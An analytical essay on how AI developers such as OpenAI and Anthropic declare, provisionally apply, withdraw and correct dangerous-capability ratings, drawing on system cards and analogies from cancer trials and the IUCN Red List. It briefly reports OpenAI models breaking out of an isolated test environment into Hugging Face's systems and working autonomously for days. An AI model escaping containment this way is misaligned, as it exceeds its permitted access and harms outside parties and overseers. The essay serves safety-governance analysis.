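In September 2026, OpenAI launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI did not run its Critical-level biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High-level tests. Requiring a lower score on every test is fairly strict. If errors were independent, a model exactly as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would score lower on all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

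The condition still assumes that a model which is weaker on the High-level tests is weaker on the Critical-level ones too. The results for the models that did take the Critical-level tests don't follow a consistent order:

| Test | Score that would suggest Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| SHP2 protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
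| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 or below | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra, yet it has the best score on two of the four tests. Some of these differences are tiny and may be due to chance, but they give little support to a single ranking of the models in biology. Skipping Luna's test was probably still safe, because none of the stronger models came close to the Critical line on most of the tests.

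For two of Astra's results, OpenAI reported whichever version of the model came closest to the threshold. This applies the assumption that capability does not fall on a small scale, across versions of one model. It makes the reported scores too high on average, but that is reasonable when the aim is to rule a threshold out, because a best result below the threshold is stronger evidence than an average below it.

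### When later models are weaker

The assumption that capability does not fall is most plausible for successive flagship models, but developers release many other models. Cheaper tiers are faster but less capable. A specialised model may improve in one field and get worse in others. Further training can also damage a skill it wasn't meant to affect.

It isn't always clear whether a decline of the last kind is real. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI suggests that the shorter answers left out details the graders were looking for. A doctor who needed those details would have received a worse answer, even though the model may well have known them.

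A developer can also weaken a model on purpose, for example by leaving hazardous biology out of its training data. The successor could be stronger at everything except the tasks the biology threshold covers. A rule that assumes capability does not fall would keep the biology safeguards in place anyway, so the developer would gain less from making the model safer.

OpenAI's 2025 system cards contain an early case of a newer model receiving a lower rating than an older one. The company then rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, including "model autonomy". In January 2025, o3-mini became its first model to be rated medium in that category, which OpenAI attributed to better coding and research engineering. In February, it rated GPT-4.5, a much larger model, low. A latch, which never lets a rating fall from one model to the next, would have rated GPT-4.5 medium if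 applied to the company's models in order of date.

Chance is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower rating. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, but not GPT-4.5, to work through problems step by step before answering, which matters a lot for long programming tasks. The two models belonged to different lines, so the monotonicity assumption gave no reason to expect GPT-4.5 to match o3-mini.

The lower rating had no practical effect either. When OpenAI revised its framework two months later, it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. It also split up the model autonomy category. It still tracks self-improvement with formal thresholds, but it only researches whether models can act for long periods without direction or survive and copy themselves. After these changes, neither rating translates to the current scale. Developers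 needn't spend effort preventing reversals between levels that carry no duties, because such reversals are harmless.

The GPT-6 family is a more important example because the levels involved carry very different duties. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Astra reached that level in September 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed on 22 September, only High.

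The difference between Astra and GPT-6 Sol is too large to be noise. On an internal test of recently disclosed flaws, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, Astra's best success rate was 31.5% and GPT-6 Sol's was 5.5%, while Luna solved nothing. In a test of breaking out of isolated software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on one each, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors if the targets are independent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also found sufficient evidence that both models were below the Critical threshold. This is stronger than a lack of evidence that they reached it, and comes close to ruling that out.

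The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. On ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks, GPT-6 Sol scored 22.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. On a test of finding flaws in large web-browser components, GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed many more tokens for its best results, and at similar token counts GPT-6 Sol was about equal on the browser test and better on ExploitGym. Whether capability fell therefore depends on how much computing the tester allows. Under OpenAI's framework, tests should use a model's most capable settings, and by that standard GPT-6 Sol is somewhat weaker at both tasks.

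GPT-6 Sol also did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging AI research and worse at writing fast code for AI chips. Neither model reached High in self-improvement, so the decline changed no rating. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been just above the High threshold, OpenAI would have had to decide whether GPT-6 Sol had dropped below it.

### What a declaration should attach to

Whether the GPT-6 ratings count as reversals depends on which models belong in the same series. The table lists OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in order of release.

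| Release in 2026 | Model | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | High |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

OpenAI's ratings go up, down and up again across the company as a whole, but they do not fall within any product tier. The Sol and Luna lines stay at High, and the specialised Cyber line moves from High to Critical, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The rules in this area work only once someone has decided whether to apply them to the whole company or to each tier separately.

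OpenAI declares capability levels for individual models, even when two models share a name. In August 2026, updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna appeared in ChatGPT under those names, while the July versions stayed in use in other products. OpenAI made a separate determination for the August versions and distinguished the two sets by month of release. This approach is precise, and it keeps a strong model's rating from carrying over to a weak one. But if every new model starts without a history, neither a latch nor a lower level for withdrawal can apply, because both depend on an earlier declaration.

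Attaching the status to a model line provides that history, but developers define their lines for commercial reasons and can change them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol as the company's new flagship. One generation later, Astra was the flagship and Sol the cheaper alternative. If the line follows the name, GPT-5.6 Sol's successor is GPT-6 Sol, and the rating stays at High. If the line follows the top position, the successor is Astra, and the rating rises to Critical. A developer could escape a latch by retiring a name and starting a new line, so a rule based on lines would need to specify in advance how the company identifies a successor.

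A model's descent is harder to manipulate than its name, so a developer could presume that any model trained further from a declared one has the same status until tests rule it out. GPT-6 Cyber would then have started at Critical because it is a version of Astra. OpenAI already does something similar internally by applying its stricter development controls to Astra-based models as a group. Google defines versions as one model if they share a foundational training run, which would support the same rule.

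Distilled models are a harder case for a rule based on descent, because a small model can be far weaker than the one it learned from. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the same types of data and training as Astra, but this doesn't show whether either learned from Astra's outputs. For a distilled model, presuming that capability has not fallen would be worthwhile only if a developer could quickly overturn the presumption with a test. OpenAI's results for Luna probably would have overturned it.

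Critical status could also attach to the developer and stay in place after it releases a weaker model, because the company would still have a Critical model worth stealing. But applying that status to every product would put the heaviest safeguards on models such as Luna, which solved none of the recent-flaw challenges.

The sensible unit for a declaration therefore depends on the duty. Protection against theft should cover the weights of the model that reached the threshold for as long as the company keeps them, and limits on release should apply to each model it offers to customers. Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress describes the company's research as a whole, so that declaration should apply to the developer. It would be odd for it to lapse because the company next released a cheap model, since staff could still use the stronger one.

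OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement falls between these cases. It is defined by a model's impact, but that impact is compared to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant. Those researchers can use any of the company's models, including unreleased ones. If a new model fell below the threshold while staff still used an older one above it daily, research would go just as fast as before. OpenAI should therefore judge this threshold by the best model available to its staff, and count a decline only when the stronger model is no longer in use.

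## Provisional declarations that bring safeguards before confirmation

Under all the rules so far, a single declaration both brings safeguards into force, which should happen quickly, and records a finding about the model, which should not have to change a few weeks later. A two-stage rule separates these steps. When a model first crosses the line, or when the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer applies the safeguards at once and announces that the status is provisional. A later decision, made with more evidence, confirms or lifts that status.

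Suppose the developer in the worked example declares the status provisionally at the first score of 50 or more. A second such score from a later version confirms it. A score of 43.6 or below lifts it, because true capability would then be below 50 with 90% confidence (50 − 1.28 × 5 = 43.6). Any score in between leaves the status provisional. With the scores of 40, 51, 46, 54, 49 and 58, the safeguards start at version 2, the status stays provisional at version 3, and the score of 54 confirms it at version 4, just as true capability passes 50.

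The next table compares this rule with two single-stage rules, assuming independent errors and formal declarations that stand once made.

| Rule | False formal declaration by version 3 | No safeguards at version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and declaration at the first crossing | 48% | 22% |
| Safeguards and declaration after two crossings in three versions | 8% | 71% |
| Safeguards at the first crossing, declaration at the second | 7% | 26% |

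The two-stage rule avoids most false declarations. It also avoids leaving version 4 unprotected nearly three-quarters of the time, which would happen if safeguards waited for the formal finding. But unnecessary safeguards still start before version 4 in 48% of cases. The formal finding is also slow, with a 28% chance of being made by version 4 and a 64% chance by version 5.

Confirmation needs better evidence than a provisional declaration. If a model line has provisional status and its true score stays at 48, the next score that either confirms or removes that status will wrongly confirm it 65% of the time, because a score of 50 or more is more likely than one of 43.6 or below. A slower study with a standard error of 2 points would score a model at 48 above the threshold of 50 only 16% of the time. The provisional safeguards give the developer time to run such a study.

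### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which none of its earlier models had needed. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 required the standard but could not rule it out.

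Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. The precaution was therefore based on particular results rather than applied to all new models.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are models that screen Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous help. According to Anthropic, more than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The company had started preparing after Sonnet 3.7, before it had a model that might need the protection. A two-stage rule depends on such preparation because a developer can't immediately apply safeguards it hasn't built.

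Anthropic described its decision to apply the higher standard to Opus 4 as proactive, but its policy seems to have required it. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed that threshold. Unlike a voluntary precaution, which a company can drop at any time, a required one can end only after the company shows that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it might return to the lower standard if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

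The wording confused at least one reader, who asked in a comment on the essay *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The safeguards were the same on the day of release, but the two cases differed in what Anthropic claimed to know and in whether it could remove the protections after further testing.

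### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to High, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. This is again the problem of small steps, which OpenAI handled by applying the safeguards before any single step looked decisive.

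The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier o3 typically got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. This selection favoured the newer model, although the gap also fits its better search skills. On a virology test, the agent failed the hard questions just as o3 had. It scored below o3 on two other tests, but during these it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long searches, so the low scores could hardly rule out dangerous capability.

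Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found errors that could waste months of a partly experienced person's time and thousands of dollars. The threshold requires a finding about novices, which this evidence supports less clearly than it supports concern about the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes a more formal trigger. OpenAI had set "canary thresholds" on three cybersecurity tests, and a model had to pass all three before it could count as High. Passing was not enough to show High capability, because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended systems. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High without being certain that it had that capability.

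The evidence for a change since GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged below High, varied from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Equal | Equal |
| CVE-Bench (34 web-application flaws) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (15 simulated network attacks) | 53% | 80% |

According to OpenAI, the older model had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. The two models' scores on that test differ by about one task in 34, or 3 points, which is well within the standard error of more than 5 points. If the canary threshold lay between 87% and 90%, the difference between passing and failing could easily have been due to chance. The improvement on Cyber Range was larger, as the newer model gained five scenarios and lost one. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result at least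 this favourable would occur 11% of the time.

An outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave less reason for alarm. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multistage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* therefore describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger.

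OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the status differently. Fortune (2026) quoted his post that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", alongside the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. This confusion is likely when a developer uses the same word for a safeguard level and a finding, and "Provisionally High" would have been clearer.

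### What OpenAI tested before declaring Astra Critical

Astra is the clearest example of both stages. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It published its notice the next day. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation and network controls, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Three days after the notice, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* correctly reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

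Over the next few weeks, OpenAI gathered evidence closer to what the threshold describes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but it might have seen material about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

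Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Just opening a web file let the attack escape the browser's protective isolation and run commands on the computer. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the notice. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so applying it to results from one browser and one operating system took some judgement.

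Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement, with the model solving 86 of 226 challenges on its FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

The provisional stage brought delays and extra computing. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Some of this disruption came from OpenAI's response to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

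OpenAI announced the Critical finding in the same post as its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release. The framework's requirement to halt development until the company had specified safeguards therefore had little practical effect. The two-stage rule may have worked as intended, because the safeguards came before the formal finding. But a less careful company could use the same procedure to delay a formal finding until it no longer had any consequences. Attaching the main duties to the provisional status would remove the incentive to delay.

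### Unconfirmed progression in cancer trials

*iRECIST* (Seymour, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017), a set of guidelines for trials of cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system, has a formal two-stage rule for a similar problem. These drugs can make a tumour look larger on a scan before it shrinks, partly because immune cells move into it. A trial that treated the first enlargement as failure might take patients off a drug that was working.

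Under iRECIST, doctors first record progression as "unconfirmed", for example when the combined diameter of the measured tumours is at least 20% and 5 millimetres above its lowest recorded value, or when a new tumour appears. They scan the patient again four to eight weeks later. If the measured tumours have grown by at least another 5 millimetres, or further new tumours have appeared, the doctors confirm the progression. If the tumours have shrunk enough, the doctors cancel the unconfirmed status, and a later enlargement has to go through both stages again. If little has changed, the status stays unconfirmed until the next scan.

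A patient who is clinically stable may stay on the drug in the meantime. The provisional stage therefore delays stopping treatment, whereas in AI it brings safeguards forward. Both rules avoid the error that is harder to undo. A patient taken off a treatment that was working may not be able to restart it, and a developer can't recover stolen weights.

iRECIST also settles two details that AI developers have mostly left open. One is the date. When a second scan confirms progression, the trial counts it from the first scan, so waiting for confirmation doesn't make the drug look better. A developer could do the same if both stages concern the same model, as with Astra. In the worked example, backdating the finding to version 2 would be wrong, because version 4's score doesn't show that version 2 was above the line.

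The trial rules also cover missing evidence. If a patient dies or leaves the trial without another scan, the unconfirmed progression counts as real. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from keeping a finding provisional, or letting it lapse, by not running the follow-up tests.

### When nobody makes the second decision

Most of the provisional statuses in AI have not gone through a clear second stage.

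| Model and area | Provisional from | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | May 2025 | Apparently no public decision either way |
| ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry | July 2025 | OpenAI carried the status forward to later models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | February 2026 | OpenAI described a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High |
| Astra, cybersecurity (Critical) | August 2026 | OpenAI confirmed it in September |

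No company appears to have lifted any of these provisional declarations. That doesn't show that every precaution was justified, because a developer that never completes its tests won't find out if one was mistaken. In August 2025 OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent, again citing the lack of definitive evidence. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, nearly seven months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still wrote of "treating" the model as High in biology.

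A provisional status can last because confirming it and lifting it both require strong evidence, and testing may not produce enough for either. Anthropic expected this, and a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy allowed for a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule it out. New releases make the problem worse, as they did for Anthropic's laboratory trials, because a company has little reason to settle the status of a model it has already replaced.

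Provisional status can therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, and at a much lower score than a formal declaration would require. Suppose the developer in the worked example applies provisional status whenever a score fails to rule out 50, which means any score above 43.6. There is a 95% chance that it does so before version 4. Even if the model line stalled at 42, well below the threshold, it would acquire the status within six versions 94% of the time. If the status then never lapsed, it would reveal very little about the model.

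An expiry date for provisional status would help, but its effect would depend on what happens when the date passes. If the status simply ended after six months, a developer could escape the duties by waiting. If it became a full declaration unless the developer had shown that the model was below the threshold, the developer would have a reason to finish the tests, though some of those declarations might be false.

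A precautionary declaration can also take the place of measurement. Once the safeguards are in place, an expensive study may seem to offer little, since confirming the capability would change nothing and a negative result might not be convincing. OpenAI continued to test GPT-5.3-Codex in biology, but most of those tests compared the model with experts on written questions, while the threshold concerns how much it could help a novice. Repeating them for each release was unlikely to settle the provisional status. A developer also needs to know how far a model is above one threshold to judge how close it is to the next. Anthropic's policy partly addressed this by requiring the company to rule out the next level, ASL-4, before releasing Opus 4.

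Repeated notices may also lose their meaning. In the worked example, the developer can justifiably say it "cannot rule out" the threshold at a score of either 44 or 51. With no other information, a score of 44 implies a 12% chance that the model is above the threshold, while 51 implies a 58% chance. Outsiders who see the same phrase for both will learn to ignore it. A developer could publish a rough probability with each notice, or at least say what result would lead it to confirm or lift the status.

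### When mistaken precaution is the cheaper error

The usual argument for provisional declarations is that applying unnecessary safeguards is a less serious error than failing to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't be sure that it could help a novice cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the agent's High classification as an example for other developers.

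The argument is strong for biology because a successful attack could kill many people, while the safeguards affect a narrow range of requests. Anthropic expected its classifiers to require only moderate extra computing and to block some legitimate questions. If a missed crossing were 20 times as harmful as unnecessary safeguards, precaution would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing was above about 5% (1/21). Even the weaker of the two notices above would meet that standard.

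The case for applying safeguards before confirmation is less clear in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that, under the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, the company sends traffic that looks risky to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but some of that traffic could come from people trying to fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit. Astra's safeguards also slow or stop some legitimate defensive work. A mistaken precaution can therefore reduce security, and the loss grows the longer the developer takes to confirm or lift the provisional status.

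## Withdrawing and correcting a declaration

Before a developer lifts a provisional status or withdraws a formal declaration, it should establish why the change is needed, because the reason determines how fast it should act.

| Reason for the change | What has changed | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement was wrong | Neither the model nor the threshold, only the score | Correct it at once, for every version the fault affected |
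| New evidence has appeared about the same model | What people know about the model | Judge the model again at once, in either direction |
| The developer has redefined the threshold | The wording | Judge past models under the old and new wordings |
| The successor is less capable | The model | Wait for confirmation before withdrawing |

One rule can't serve all of these cases. Suppose the developer in the worked example declares at 50 and withdraws only after two scores in a row below 45. It declares at version 2, on a score of 51, and later finds that a scoring fault had added 5 points. The corrected score of 46 would not have led to a declaration. But if the developer treats it as one more score, the false declaration would stand indefinitely, because neither the corrected score nor any of the later ones (46, 54, 49 and 58) is below 45.

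The remedy is to redo the decisions in order with the corrected scores. The scores become 40, 46, 46, 54, 49 and 58, so the developer would have declared at version 4, when true capability actually passed the threshold. The lower level for withdrawing still keeps that correct declaration in place at version 5.

A developer can retract a declaration and still keep the safeguards. With no other information, a score of 46 leaves a 21% chance that true capability is above the threshold of 50, which is too high to rule out a crossing with 90% confidence. The developer should retract its finding that version 2 had crossed the threshold, but keep provisional safeguards until it has better evidence.

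### Recovery and error on the Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List, which rates how close species are to extinction, has separate rules for moving a species to a lower category and for correcting a mistaken listing. Its three threatened categories, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, each have numerical criteria for population size, rate of decline and range. Assessors may move a species to a lower category only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years. If the original listing was a mistake, they correct it without delay, but they must check the species against all the criteria again. They also move species to higher categories without delay.

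Each change needs a recorded reason. A "genuine" change means the risk to the species rose or fell. Other reasons include new information, revised criteria, incorrect data, misapplied criteria and changes in taxonomy, such as when biologists split one species into two. A change in taxonomy is roughly like an AI company moving a name such as Sol from its flagship to a cheaper tier.

The Iberian lynx is a case of genuine recovery. The number of mature animals grew from 62 in 2001 to 648 in 2022, and IUCN moved the species from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2015 and to Vulnerable in 2024. Under the criterion for very small populations, Endangered means fewer than 250 mature animals and Vulnerable fewer than 1,000.

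The snow leopard moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2017 without any such recovery. Its assessors concluded that there were probably more than 2,500 mature animals and that numbers were falling too slowly for the species to count as Endangered. The Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation charity, objected that the evidence was too weak. The assessors had not claimed that the species had recovered, so conservationists could argue about the estimate alone.

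IUCN also keeps corrections out of its measure of progress, the Red List Index, which tracks extinction risk across whole groups of species and counts only genuine changes. When better information shows that an earlier category was wrong, the compilers revise it as well as the current one, so the index doesn't record an improvement that never happened. A developer that corrects a score should likewise correct the old entries in its history and mark them as corrected.

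The five-year period itself is too long for AI. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, time horizons would double about 20 times in five years. A more sensible period might be two successive versions in the same model line, or several months of testing.

Over five years, assessors can distinguish a species' lasting recovery from a few good breeding seasons, but a model's weights stay the same however long the developer waits. Waiting helps with a model because it allows further testing and gives testers time to learn how to use the model well. For example, a developer that had withdrawn a declaration because of Claude Opus 4.7's first *InferenceBench* result might have had to restore it once testers found a better prompt.

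A developer that wants to escape its duties has a reason to present every low score as correcting an earlier error, because corrections have no waiting period. A developer that claims an error should have to identify the fault, show how it changed the score, and apply the correction to every model given the same test. A genuine fault will often affect some models whose status the developer would rather not change.

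### Three corrections to AI measurements

Three organisations that measure AI models corrected their published results in 2026. None of these corrections appears to have reversed a company's declaration, but each could have if a company had relied on the original figure.

In March, METR corrected the statistical model it uses to convert test results into time horizons. It re-estimated AI models it had already measured, and the horizons of recent ones fell by up to 20%. If a developer had set a threshold of 300 minutes and declared it reached when METR published an estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, a cut of more than about 6% would have put the estimate below the threshold. The declaration would have had weak support even before the correction, because METR's confidence interval for that model was wide.

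A 20% cut equals about 0.32 of a doubling, or 29 days of progress at METR's rate. By the time the developer learned of the error, a newer model might well have passed 300 minutes on the corrected scale. The declaration about Opus 4.5 would still need correcting, but the developer's overall status might not change. The date of the crossing would change, which matters to anyone using these dates to forecast the next crossing.

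The same correction affects estimates of the pace of progress. If it lowers the score at the end of a year by 20% and leaves the score at the start unchanged, a measured doubling time of 89 days lengthens to about 97. The correction could therefore change whether a threshold based on the rate of progress is met, even if no single model falls back below a capability threshold.

In April, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests general reasoning, revised the launch results for ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The March version of its paper listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best of the leading models, with a score of 0.37%. The April version listed Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. The revision therefore rescored models that ARC Prize had already tested and changed which one came first.

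No plausible threshold lies between 0.37% and 0.50%, so the revision would not have affected a declaration based on a fixed score, though it might have affected one based on rank. For example, a company might run its full tests only on a model that beats the best earlier one. A revision like this one would change which earlier model was best, so the company would have to check whether it had skipped any tests because of the old ranking.

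Epoch AI made a more extensive correction to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In June it published a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier, Tier 4, now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in July 2025. The figure usually given for the best model at launch, about 5%, is still based on the original 50 problems, so comparing it with scores on the new version would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

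Errors in a test's answers tend to hide ability, because the grader rejects correct work. As an extreme case, suppose 42% of a test's problems were flawed and the grader rejected every correct answer to them. A perfect model would score 58%, and a developer with a threshold of 50% would not declare the capability until a model could solve about 86% of the problems (50 / 58). The real effect was probably smaller, since not every error makes a correct answer fail. But correcting such errors can reveal that a model crossed the threshold some time ago, so the developer should act on the correction without waiting for the next release.

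Rescoring requires only the old pass and fail results if the change was to the curve-fitting, as with METR's. It requires the models' old answers if the answer key was corrected, and a new run of the models if a problem was rewritten. A developer that has deleted the answers or retired the model may not be able to check whether its old declaration was right, so it should keep both the answers and the model for as long as the declaration has consequences.

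### New evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) asked several specialists whether the models should be rated Critical instead.

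Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework would put the models at Critical. They had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

The wording could also support the opposite answer, as Johnson acknowledged. The criterion for Critical based on unknown flaws covers those "of all severity levels", and it isn't clear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. It also refers to many hardened systems, while the incident involved far fewer. The other criterion, based on new kinds of attack, seems to fit better, but someone would still have to decide whether the targets were well protected and the strategy was new.

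The harder problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't act alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, applied the Critical description to the "internally deployed model", which suggests he meant the unreleased one. If that model did the difficult parts, the incident shows little about whether Sol could have done them. OpenAI could have tested this by having Sol attempt the same attack alone in a closed simulation.

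An incident like this can raise a rating but hardly ever lower one, because a failed attack would have shown little about the models' full ability. The developer therefore should not have to wait for a second incident, as a persistence rule would require. The evidence justified reviewing the rating immediately, with provisional safeguards during the review.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after its review. In its 7 August notice about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had evaluated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and assessed them at High "rather than Critical". The sentence doesn't give the date of that assessment or the reasons for it, so it could be a new judgement made after the incident or a restatement of the July rating. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had designated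 at that level, so it had not raised either model in the incident to Critical.

High may well have been the right rating for Sol. Irregular's later tests, for example, found a wide gap between Sol and Astra. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reconsidered the rating and kept it, or never reconsidered it. A short written decision would have shown which, even without the technical details.

The incident could also have changed OpenAI's duties without changing the rating. In February, critics accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework requires against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not shown it could work independently for long periods. According to Nolan, the models in the July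 incident reportedly worked on their own for days. Under OpenAI's reading, that seems to make the extra safeguards apply at a High rating. A review of new evidence should therefore cover both the rating and every condition attached to it.

### When the wording changes

A company can also change a model's status by rewriting the threshold. Suppose the developer in the worked example declares version 4 above the threshold on its score of 54, then raises the threshold to 55. If it applies the new threshold only to later models, version 5, which scores 49, will seem to have dropped below a threshold that version 4 met. Judging version 4 again would show readers that it doesn't meet the new threshold either.

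Judging models under both the old and new definitions distinguishes a change in the models from a change in the definition. The developer needs to do this for the models it had declared above the threshold and for those it had ruled out, which a broader definition might now include.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed several times since 2025. Version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, distinguished the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. A later model could automate entry-level work, which would have crossed the old threshold, yet meet neither condition of the current one.

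In version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that the doubling condition refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote in its update log that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's own changelog it described the revisions as mostly clarifications and acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Anthropic could show whether the difference mattered by stating how recent models fared under each reading.

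In July, version 3.4 covered another case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI. Suppose the normal pace is a ninefold gain per year, and a shortage of chips would have cut it to threefold. If AI tools keep the pace at ninefold, each year brings as much progress as two years would have without them (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

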